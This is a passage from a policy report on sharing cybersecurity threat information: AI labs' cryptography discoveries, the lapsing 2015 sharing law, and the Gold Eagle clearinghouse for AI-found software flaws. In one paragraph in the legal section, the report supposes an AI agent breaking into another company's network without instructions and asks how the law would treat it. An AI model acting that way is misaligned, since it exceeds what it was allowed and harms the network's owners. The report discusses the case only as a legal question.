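Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data, has not seen much change in sharing while Congress has left the legal protections without a long-term renewal. But security companies share such data routinely, so they may not be typical. A hospital reporting its first serious break-in has less experience with sharing and more to fear from it.

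This pattern fits the older finding that strong communities formed where an established association faced a specific threat. Organisations seem to share information when they know the recipients and get something useful back. A lab that sends CISA details of a closed account should therefore hear whether any operator found a match. Otherwise, neither the lab nor anyone trying to measure the system can tell whether the lab's reports help.

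### The lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. They concern the replacements for RSA, elliptic curve cryptography and similar methods that protect much of today's internet traffic. A large quantum computer could break those methods, so NIST, the US standards agency, has issued post-quantum standards that should resist one. They include ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position, for example, is very hard. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the calculations faster but may help an attacker.

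According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic shared drafts of its papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication. The weekend before the papers came out, The Guardian reported that labs had significant unpublished cryptographic findings. That same weekend, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel to assess such discoveries. Several members had been studying the drafts since November 16, so the group could publish its view on the same day as the papers.

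One paper presents a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The other three strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of those standards.

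A structured lattice consists of k blocks, each of size n. If k stays fixed, the number of steps the new attack takes grows roughly like n to the power log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. When n doubles from 256 to 512, n to the power log n rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, leaving out constants, which are enormous here, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, and the number of steps in the attack also rises steeply with k.

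CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether these improvements will ever threaten real systems. It still recommended moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. Organisations should choose the highest security level their applications can support, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. On December 3 NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk systems. NIST had already chosen a backup standard, HQC, that uses different mathematics.

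### The discoveries behind the official warnings

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call, but that the NSA did not name the affected systems.

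On December 5, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warning was unrelated to the lattice papers. Until then, it had been easy to assume a connection. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the connection was unclear, though the NSA had mentioned several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses, so moving to them is the remedy. The two companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

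The lattice papers, which anyone can check, describe a theoretical attack on the new standards. The secret discoveries affect older methods that people rely on today, and operators have to trust what the government and the labs say about how serious the discoveries are.

In the meantime, operators had only hints. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quoted a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. He said his company had received a briefing, and he warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Yet the NSA had suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet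 move. Someone running a control system could not tell from these statements whether longer keys would protect it for a while or waste money.

The labs have good reasons to keep the details secret. No single patch can repair a weakness in the mathematics, and every product that uses the method stays exposed until its owner replaces the method. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. An operator with old equipment will probably need longer. If the labs named the exact method, anyone with a strong model could start searching in the right place. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect data they have already copied.

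Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, not the NSA, should speak for it publicly. He also warns that making major upgrades in a panic is expensive. Prince's post supports his case, because it hinted to attackers where to look while operators still had no official confirmation.

The lattice papers suggest a practical compromise in which the government could brief a panel such as CIRG in confidence and let it publish which systems to replace first, how soon, and whether longer keys help. If the weaknesses affect RSA and elliptic curve cryptography in general, naming those systems would tell attackers little, because they would look there first. If only an obscure variant is weak, naming it could reveal most of the secret, so the panel would have to be vaguer.

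How the government treats labs that report such discoveries will also affect what labs report later. By December 7 the NSA had imposed a halt on AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work, according to Soghoian, who cites Reuters. A halt reduces the number of dangerous secrets that could leak, but it also gives a lab reason to report late, or not to look at all, if reporting may end a line of its research. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. The labs have an interest in continuing their research, but CIRG also wants them to keep testing cryptography and to share more of what they learn, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. Operators choosing a replacement could use that information, and most of it would be much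 safer to publish than a successful attack.

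## What legal protection does sharing need?

Companies that share threat information need protection from lawsuits, regulators and public records requests, and they need to know that this protection won't lapse soon. In the United States, most of the protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law). The law seems to cover software flaws well, records of AI misuse only partly, and general warnings about unreleased models hardly at all. It will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

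### Why a lawyer may advise silence

A hospital that warns other hospitals about an intruder in its network takes several legal risks. Patients whose records the intruder copied could use the warning as evidence of poor security, and a regulator could open an investigation because of it. If a copy goes to a government agency, a journalist could request it under public records laws. The hospital might also lose legal privilege, the right to keep certain confidential work with its lawyers out of court, if it shares its investigators' findings. Any log files it shares may contain patients' names, which privacy laws protect. Competing hospital chains that regularly exchange information may also face accusations of collusion under antitrust law.

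Tim Pawlenty, then a bank lobbyist, listed several of these fears while Congress was debating the law, as emptywheel's *Tim Pawlenty Makes It Clear Banks Want Immunity for Negligence* (2015) records. He also worried that competitors would see a bank's proprietary systems. In Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026), Mary Alexander Myers of the law firm Jones Day tells companies to assume that regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share.

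The antitrust risk was probably always small, since the US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing threat information would not normally break the law. But a company gains little from warning others, so even a small legal risk can deter it from sharing.

### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The law protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability, such as signs that an attacker is scouting a network, methods of defeating a security control, tricks that get an employee to let an attacker in, and the harm an incident has caused. The legal term covers much more than the addresses and file fingerprints that companies usually exchange as threat indicators.

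A defensive measure is an action, device or technique, such as a firewall rule, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. Measures that break into or substantially harm somebody else's system without consent do not qualify, so a company gets no protection for hacking back at its attacker.

The table follows *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), the official guide to the law from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice.

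| Legal risk | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the sharing | Immunity for private organisations | When sharing with the government, only certain channels count |
| Antitrust claims | Exemption for private organisations that exchange threat information or help one another | Collusion under the cover of cybersecurity stays illegal |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use the information to regulate an organisation's lawful activity, including through enforcement | Agencies may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |
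| Public records requests | Exemption from federal, state and local disclosure laws | Covers only the indicators and defensive measures |
| Loss of privilege or trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government waives neither | Protects only rights the company already had |
| Laws that forbid disclosure, including privacy laws | The permission to share overrides them | The sharing must meet all the law's conditions |

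To qualify for protection, a company has to share for a cybersecurity purpose, secure the information against unauthorised access and respect any lawful restrictions that came with it. It must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. In a deceptive email, for example, it can keep the sender's address and the malicious link but usually has to remove the recipients' names. It can keep a name if others need it to recognise the attack, as when criminals send such emails from one hijacked account at a large company. The entire contents of a hacked computer would probably not qualify, although indicators taken from it would.

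Immunity from lawsuits depends on which agency receives the information. A company gets immunity if it shares through CISA's automated feed, web form or email address, or with its own federal regulator. The immunity also covers follow-up talks with any agency about an indicator the company has already shared in one of these ways. A company that goes to the FBI first gets the other protections but not the immunity, even if the FBI forwards the information immediately. An operator in the middle of an attack could easily make this mistake.

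City and state governments do not get immunity or the antitrust exemption, but their electricity, gas and water services do, because the law treats those services as private organisations. This covers the waterworks that many small towns run themselves.

The immunity covers only the sharing, not the break-in, so patients can still sue the hospital for careless security. A 2015 emptywheel post raised the concern that a company could avoid a product recall or a Federal Trade Commission suit by reporting a flaw it had chosen not to fix. This objection has some force because regulators are limited in how they can use the company's report. A regulator that learns of the flaw from a customer or a researcher can presumably still act, but it may have to show that its evidence did not come from that report.

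### How the definitions fit AI

A flaw found by an AI model is the easiest case. DHS and DOJ give as examples a software publisher sharing a flaw in its own product and a researcher sharing a way into an industrial control system. The law's definition does not depend on who or what found the flaw, so a lab's description should qualify, along with the exploit that proves it and the patch that fixes it. The secret weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported would probably qualify too, because the law covers any attribute of software or a procedure that could help defeat a security control.

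Immunity for sharing a flaw has two gaps, though. It does not excuse a lab that broke into someone's live system to find the flaw. The law also leaves contracts in force, so a lab that found the flaw while checking a customer's confidential code may need the customer's permission to tell anyone else.

Records of misuse are harder to classify. In the earlier example of a user who asked a model to write code for attacking pump controllers, the user's internet address and the code samples are probably indicators, but the whole conversation probably is not. The guide urges particular care with text that users have written, so the lab should share only the parts that describe the attack. It may be able to include the customer's name if others need it to detect the attack, but in most cases the address and the code would be enough.

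It may also be unclear whether an activity counts as a threat under the law, which excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A request for working attack code aimed at a particular utility would probably count, while questions about how pump controllers work might not, even from a suspicious account. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, is also a doubtful case because it may break the lab's terms without harming the security of the lab's systems. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance wants Congress to add distillation attacks to the law, although he told Roll Call that the present definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

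An AI agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions probably counts as a threat, because the legal definition requires a harmful action but not a human attacker. The lab could then share the technical details under the law, but the victim could still sue the lab over the break-in.

A lab that wants to warn CISA about an unreleased model has the least legal protection. If it reports only that the model can break into well-defended networks, the report describes no attack and perhaps no specific vulnerability. A technique the model used in testing would probably qualify for protection as a method of defeating a security control, but the general warning probably would not. To protect the warning, the lab would need a confidentiality agreement with the agency or would have to rely on other laws that protect trade secrets. This is awkward because the general warning would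 help attackers least if it leaked.

Courts do not have to accept these readings, because the guide does not have the force of law. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. The law also does not explicitly mention operational technology, although the guide's examples include industrial control systems.

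### A law renewed a few months at a time

Congress passed CISA 2015 with a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). A later spending law extended it to September 30, 2026. The next extension moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Sources differ on how often the law has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) counts "a handful".

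On December 8 the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government through March 19, 2027 and extend the law again. The bill had support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it when Matishak wrote.

Industry wants the information sharing law renewed for longer. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that faster, AI-assisted attacks make a long renewal more urgent. Banks and utilities are among the industries that want protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House version of the defence bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not.

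The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only with an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to what CISA did about online disinformation under President Biden, whose administration denied that this work infringed free speech. His amendment has little to do with threat indicators. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency, as many people call both "CISA". The Trump administration also wants a straightforward extension.

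Prospects for renewal look better in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, the likely next chair of the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal without changes. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to update it for AI. That seems sensible, because a dispute over new definitions close to a deadline could cause another lapse.

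Privacy was one of the main concerns in 2015. The law requires companies to remove only the irrelevant personal information they know about, and overrides privacy laws that would otherwise forbid the sharing. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law. This is reassuring about the automated feed, whose standard format leaves little room for personal details, but less so about conversations with AI models, in which people discuss their health, money and work. If Congress extends the law to more records of AI misuse, it should also limit how much of a conversation a lab may pass on.

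### Did sharing fall during the lapses?

There is little evidence that the law's expiry reduced information sharing. When it first expired, American Banker's *Key cybersecurity law expires, leaving banks exposed* reported that legal reviews would probably slow or even stop the flow of information. That was a prediction, and there seem to be no published counts of what companies shared before, during and after a lapse.

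Sharing remained legal without the law. Morrison Foerster advised companies to record their reasons for sharing, involve their lawyers and review existing agreements. A company that followed this advice would probably have shared more slowly.

Daniel saw little change among established participants, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Any such effect would be hard to see in statistics, because an organisation that never joined is not counted as a loss.

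CISA's automated feed also shows that legal protection is not enough to get organizations to take part. The number of non-federal participants fell from 304 in late 2022 to 87 in 2024, while the law was fully in force. The number of indicators later recovered from 1 million to 10 million, but one company supplied 89% of the data. Milton Mueller, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, told Global Finance that the feed "accomplishes nothing" and that plenty of sharing happens elsewhere. But participants interviewed by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general called the feed useful.

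A long lapse might do more harm than the short ones. The law also authorises companies to have security firms monitor their networks, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the market for these services could collapse without the law. A collapse seems unlikely, but a six-week lapse is too short to show whether one would happen.

### Could a report to Gold Eagle be used against a bank?

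Soon after the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that submitting flaws to it could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). For example, a bank might report a flaw in its payment software on March 1 and plan to install a patch on May 1. If an attacker used the flaw to steal customers' data on April 10, the report would be dated proof that the bank had known about the flaw for 40 days.

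If the 2015 sharing law applies, nobody can sue the bank for making the report, and regulators cannot use it to penalise the bank's lawful conduct. But the customers can still sue over the theft, and they could probably get the bank's internal emails about the flaw, which would show the same 40 days. So the report may add less risk than the lawyer suggests, at least for a bank that keeps good records.

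The law may not cover every submission to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run together. A flaw reported through CISA's web form should qualify for immunity, but one that a bank reports only to the Treasury might not, unless the Treasury counts as the bank's regulator. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no official guidance on what confidentiality protections would apply. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, made a similar complaint in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* and said companies may be especially reluctant to report flaws that do not yet have a fix.

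Receiving information from Gold Eagle could create obligations too. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says bank regulators may mention the clearinghouse in future guidance on how banks should manage flaws. An examiner might then ask why a bank had not acted on an alert. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* advises companies to consider, before joining, whether they can meet faster patching deadlines and whether customer agreements restrict what they may share.

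*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, suggests that the terms of participation in Gold Eagle, or other government policies, could provide protection if the 2015 law lapses or does not apply. A contract could require the agencies to keep a report confidential, use it only for repairs and warn the company before passing it on. It could not stop a customer from suing, because the customer would not have signed it, and an agency could not use it to exempt itself from public records law. These terms would be worth having, and the government could write them without Congress, but they cannot fully replace the 2015 law.

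Barney wants Congress to go further and protect companies that report their own flaws from other legal consequences. Without limits, this would create the loophole that emptywheel feared, since a company could report a flaw and then leave it unfixed. A better arrangement would protect the company from penalties for a fixed period while it fixes the flaw. Plants that can patch only during planned shutdowns would need a longer period than office networks, and would have to use other protections in the meantime.

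### Legal cover for meetings

Government and industry also need to discuss problems that are too broad for a list of indicators, such as a flaw that affects power and water companies at the same time. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many groups that advise the government to meet in public, where few operators would describe their weaknesses.

For nearly two decades, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) solved this problem because it was exempt from some of the act's requirements, including open meetings. Operators in each sector formed a council and chose their own representatives, who met with a matching council of government officials. The two councils could plan together and agree on recommendations in private.

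The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025 and did not replace it for more than a year. During that time, the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). This is better evidence of lost sharing than anything available on the lapses of the 2015 law, though it concerns only one industry.

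On July 1, 2026 the department established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It restores the exemption and adds councils for regions, for industries that serve several sectors, and for problems that cross sectors. It will operate for two years unless the department extends it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

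The biggest change is that CISA's director now approves the councils, their leaders and their members. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring the right companies together quickly in an emergency, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a group for infrastructure operators, warns that more federal control could make discussions less candid. The founding notice also leaves out many details from CIPAC's charter, such as rules on meetings, ethics and records. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Bob Kolasky, another former CISA official, said it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on what the administration had scrapped.

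The new structure helps frontier labs. AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so labs had no obvious council under CIPAC. The director can now add a lab to an existing sector, where it could privately discuss an unreleased model with the operators most likely to face attacks that use similar models. The exemption from open-meeting rules does not give immunity from lawsuits, so a lab that shares technical details in such a meeting would still need the protection of the 2015 law or a contract.

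## How should flaws found by AI be checked, ranked and fixed?

The maintainers who write patches need reports that somebody has already checked, cleared of duplicates and ranked by danger. The US government set up Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, to do this work. Good ranking would get the worst flaws fixed sooner, but the backlog would keep growing unless maintainers also gained time or help to write patches. Nearly five months after the launch, the government seems to have published no figures on how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many flaws it has helped fix.

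### A report's route through Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of EO 14409, as published in the Federal Register, requires the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping teams from searching the same code for the same flaws. The clearinghouse must also find and validate flaws, set priorities for repair and coordinate the distribution of patches. CISA's August 14 fact sheet, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes Gold Eagle more narrowly, as "a software capability" that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, validates them and removes duplicates.

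Gold Eagle sends reports to an older platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation, hosts VINCE and runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts help researchers and software makers agree on how to fix a flaw and when to publish it. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that Gold Eagle sorts reports first. Those that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE.

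Theori reported Copy Fail, a Linux flaw, in March, too early for Gold Eagle to handle, but the case shows how the process might work. Theori would submit its description and its exploit. Gold Eagle's software would compare them with earlier submissions, to avoid opening two cases for the same flaw, and would check that the flaw was real. CERT/CC's analysts could then bring the kernel team and suppliers such as Red Hat and SUSE into one case. Nobody told the suppliers' private mailing list about Copy Fail, so this step alone might have removed much of the delay between the fix appearing in public code and updates reaching users.

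The kernel team would still write the patch, possibly with help. A senior White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government were working together to rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. When Gold Eagle launched in July, its administrators were still building a way to send details of flaws to those affected without leaking them. Once a patch was ready, operators would need notice of what to update and how urgently. The government has said little about this step, including whether a small water company would receive the notice directly.

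CISA wants people to keep using VINCE directly for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and a company under attack should still report the incident through the ordinary channels. But the distinction between traditional and AI-found flaws is unclear. A person chose where to look for Copy Fail and an AI tool did the searching, so Theori could reasonably have reported it by either route. That would do little harm as long as both routes led to the same case in VINCE.

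The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. In the firm's *Gold Eagle*, she recommends that the government record how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often flaws come back, both before and after a new programme starts. Without the earlier figures, even a large number of fixes would not show that Gold Eagle had helped, because maintainers might have made the same fixes anyway.

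### Who should hear first?

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw. EO 14409 does not specify who should be told first, and a lab that reports to Gold Eagle may tell federal agencies before it tells the maintainer. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he does not expect anyone to see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw. He thinks finders will use it when they know a flaw needs national coordination. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows finders to report anonymously through VINCE.

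Researchers also have reason to ask how the NSA would use submitted flaws. The Treasury must consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, and the NSA could use an unpatched flaw for spying as well as for defence. The order does not specify whether an agency may use a submitted flaw for spying before the software's maker has fixed it. A published rule against this would make Gold Eagle easier to trust, but agencies would lose some intelligence.

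A sensible order would be to tell the maintainer on the first day and, once the maintainer confirms the flaw, the suppliers who have to build the patch into their own versions. Most operators should hear about the flaw only when the patch is ready, because telling thousands of them earlier would probably leak it, and many could do little about it. If attackers are already using the flaw, operators need to know at once which machines to disconnect or shield, though they rarely need to know exactly what is wrong with the code.

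### The lists that already exist

Several public lists and rules already help organisations decide what to fix.

| List or rule | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | A programme that CISA funds | Gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that everyone can tell they mean the same one |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | Adds details such as severity and the products affected |
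| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA | Lists flaws that attackers already use |
| Binding Operational Directive 26-04 | CISA | Tells civilian federal agencies which flaws to fix quickly and which can wait |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | Collects and ranks flaws found with AI, including some that are not yet public |

Some flaws become public without appearing on these lists. In April the researcher Jakob Wolffhechel described 89 flaws in Citrix XenServer, which runs many virtual computers on one machine. They had no patches and no CVE numbers, so SANS (2026), a security training organisation, left them out of its list of new vulnerabilities. An operator who tracked only numbered flaws would have missed them. Gold Eagle could open a case for such flaws and press for patches, but only if somebody reported them.

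CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rests on firmer evidence, because CISA (2026) adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are actively using it, though by then somebody has usually been attacked. The catalogue also shows that attackers use old flaws. Several of those added on August 26 were between four and eleven years old and had long had patches, according to the compliance website compliancehub.wiki (2026). Finding new flaws faster does not protect an organisation from old ones it has not fixed.

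CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04 on June 10, eight days after the president signed EO 14409. The directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly but lets them put off lower-risk ones. Deadlines can be very short. In May, agencies had two weeks to deal with Copy Fail. In October, CISA gave them only until Thursday of the same week to fix flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password, according to *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies do not have to follow the directive, but they can borrow its approach.

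Some choice about which flaws to fix first is unavoidable. On July 14, the day the White House announced Gold Eagle, Microsoft's monthly release covered 622 vulnerabilities, and SANS (2026) counted another 427 in Chromium, the code underlying Microsoft's Edge browser. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". In September the agency stopped publishing its weekly roundups of new vulnerabilities to concentrate on ranking (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*).

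Congress has considered putting the CVE programme into law. This could give it a stronger foundation, but officials warned against rules that would make it harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Their concern seems reasonable while the number of reports is changing quickly. A law could guarantee funding and a public catalogue without specifying how the programme handles each report.

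Moussouris, writing at Luta Security, doubts that any central body can rank flaws correctly for everyone. She notes that two and possibly three of the four criteria in Directive 26-04 depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw in file-sharing software may be urgent for a bank whose server is open to the internet, but minor for a hospital whose server sits behind other protections. Her objection applies mainly to installing patches. The order in which maintainers should write patches depends more on facts that are the same for everybody, such as how widely the software is used and whether attackers have an exploit. Gold Eagle should therefore be more useful for ranking maintainers' work than operators' work. It can still give operators those common facts and let them add what they know about their own machines.

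### The queue in numbers

Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 AI-generated reports a week, of which 300 describe real, distinct flaws and the rest are false alarms or duplicates. If maintainers can fix 200 flaws a week, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. If they fix flaws in order of arrival, a flaw reported at the end of that year waits 26 weeks, however dangerous it is.

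Suppose also that 30 of the 300 real flaws are dangerous, meaning an attacker could use them to do serious harm. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that maintainers choose only among the week's new flaws.

| How maintainers choose | Dangerous flaws left after a year | All flaws left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 520 | 5,200 |
| Ranking picks out 27 of the 30 dangerous flaws, the rest at random | About 57 | 5,200 |
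| Perfect ranking | 0 | 5,200 |
| At random, but with 300 fixes a week | 0 | 0 |

Even imperfect ranking removes almost nine tenths of the danger in this example. But the backlog is the same in the first three rows, because ranking doesn't produce more patches. Even perfect ranking would not be enough once more than 200 dangerous flaws arrived each week. That could happen if AI found about seven times as many flaws, or if better models made more of the existing ones dangerous. Attackers can also combine flaws. Copy Fail was useful only to someone who already had an account on the machine, so ranking each flaw separately could place both Copy Fail and the flaw that gave the attacker an account too low.

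The example also treats the 200 fixes as a common pool, although maintainers can't easily repair one another's code. If 20 of the dangerous flaws are in one library whose two volunteers can fix five a week, 15 will wait even if everybody agrees that they are urgent. The engineers that officials promised at the launch would then help more than a better ranking, because they could write and test patches for the volunteers to review.

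Commercial vendors need a way to handle reports too. In July the NSA (2026), CISA and foreign partners published guidance on setting up a disclosure programme. Moussouris criticised the guidance for leaving out the international standard on handling reports after they arrive, including how to investigate and fix the flaw. A company with a reporting address but nobody assigned to fix flaws would gain little from Gold Eagle.

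Checking reports and removing duplicates could help with the backlog. Suppose maintainers spend one hour checking each report and six hours fixing each real flaw. They would then spend 1,000 hours a week on checking and 1,200 on fixing. If Gold Eagle removed 600 of the 700 useless reports, maintainers would save 600 hours, enough for 100 more fixes a week. The backlog would stop growing without any new maintainers. In practice the gain would be smaller, because volunteers may spend the saved time on something else, and the person who checks a report cannot always fix the code.

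Anthropic's figures suggest that repairs are speeding up but reports are growing faster. Soon after Gold Eagle's launch, Luta Security counted 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported, leaving about 1,500 without a patch. By November 2, the number of patches had risen to 629, but the number of reports without one had roughly tripled. Some of those unpatched reports may be false alarms.

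### Can one clearinghouse coordinate the search?

Gold Eagle cannot stop nonparticipants from scanning the same code. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive. Researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like and writing to maintainers directly. She thinks the program could more realistically keep government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Participating labs could also save some computing power.

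Too much coordination, such as reserving a piece of software for one team, could be harmful because a second search sometimes finds flaws the first one missed. This is especially likely when the second team uses a newer model. Participants would do better to record which model searched which version of the code, and how thoroughly, so that others could decide whether another search was worth the money.

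It is less clear whether Gold Eagle needs to validate reports. Lorenc called concern about validation "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense as they have refined their use of Mythos and similar models. Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms supports this. Moussouris, however, argues that validation is still largely human work, even at Anthropic.

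They may be describing different senders. A lab with the newest model can test a flaw before reporting it, so Gold Eagle can add little beyond a second check. Somebody with a cheap model and no experience may send a maintainer ten plausible but wrong reports in an afternoon. Gold Eagle could save maintainers the most time on reports like these, but the people who send them are unlikely to know about it or take part in it. To save that time, maintainers would need a simple way to forward unchecked reports to Gold Eagle and get back only the ones it confirms.

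### Are there enough analysts?

Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait in VINCE for weeks or months before an analyst looked at them, and Gold Eagle would then have moved part of the queue from the maintainers to Carnegie Mellon.

In response, the institute plans to have VINCE use AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC, Paul Ruggiero, a senior editor and content strategist there, told Cybersecurity Dive. This should help with sorting, but it would help less when two suppliers disagree about a publication date or a vendor does not answer, because a person then has to contact them directly.

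The number of analysts needed depends heavily on how many flaws Gold Eagle takes on. If each case in the example took an analyst two working days, coordinating all 300 real flaws would require 120 analysts, while coordinating only the 30 dangerous ones would require 12. This supports Moussouris's advice not to "boil the ocean" and Lorenc's view that the clearinghouse is for flaws that need national coordination. A flaw in one small program with one responsive maintainer does not need federal coordination.

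Staff experience matters as well as the number of staff, because much of this work depends on knowing whom to call at a software company and being someone whose call they will take. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

### Could private hubs do the job?

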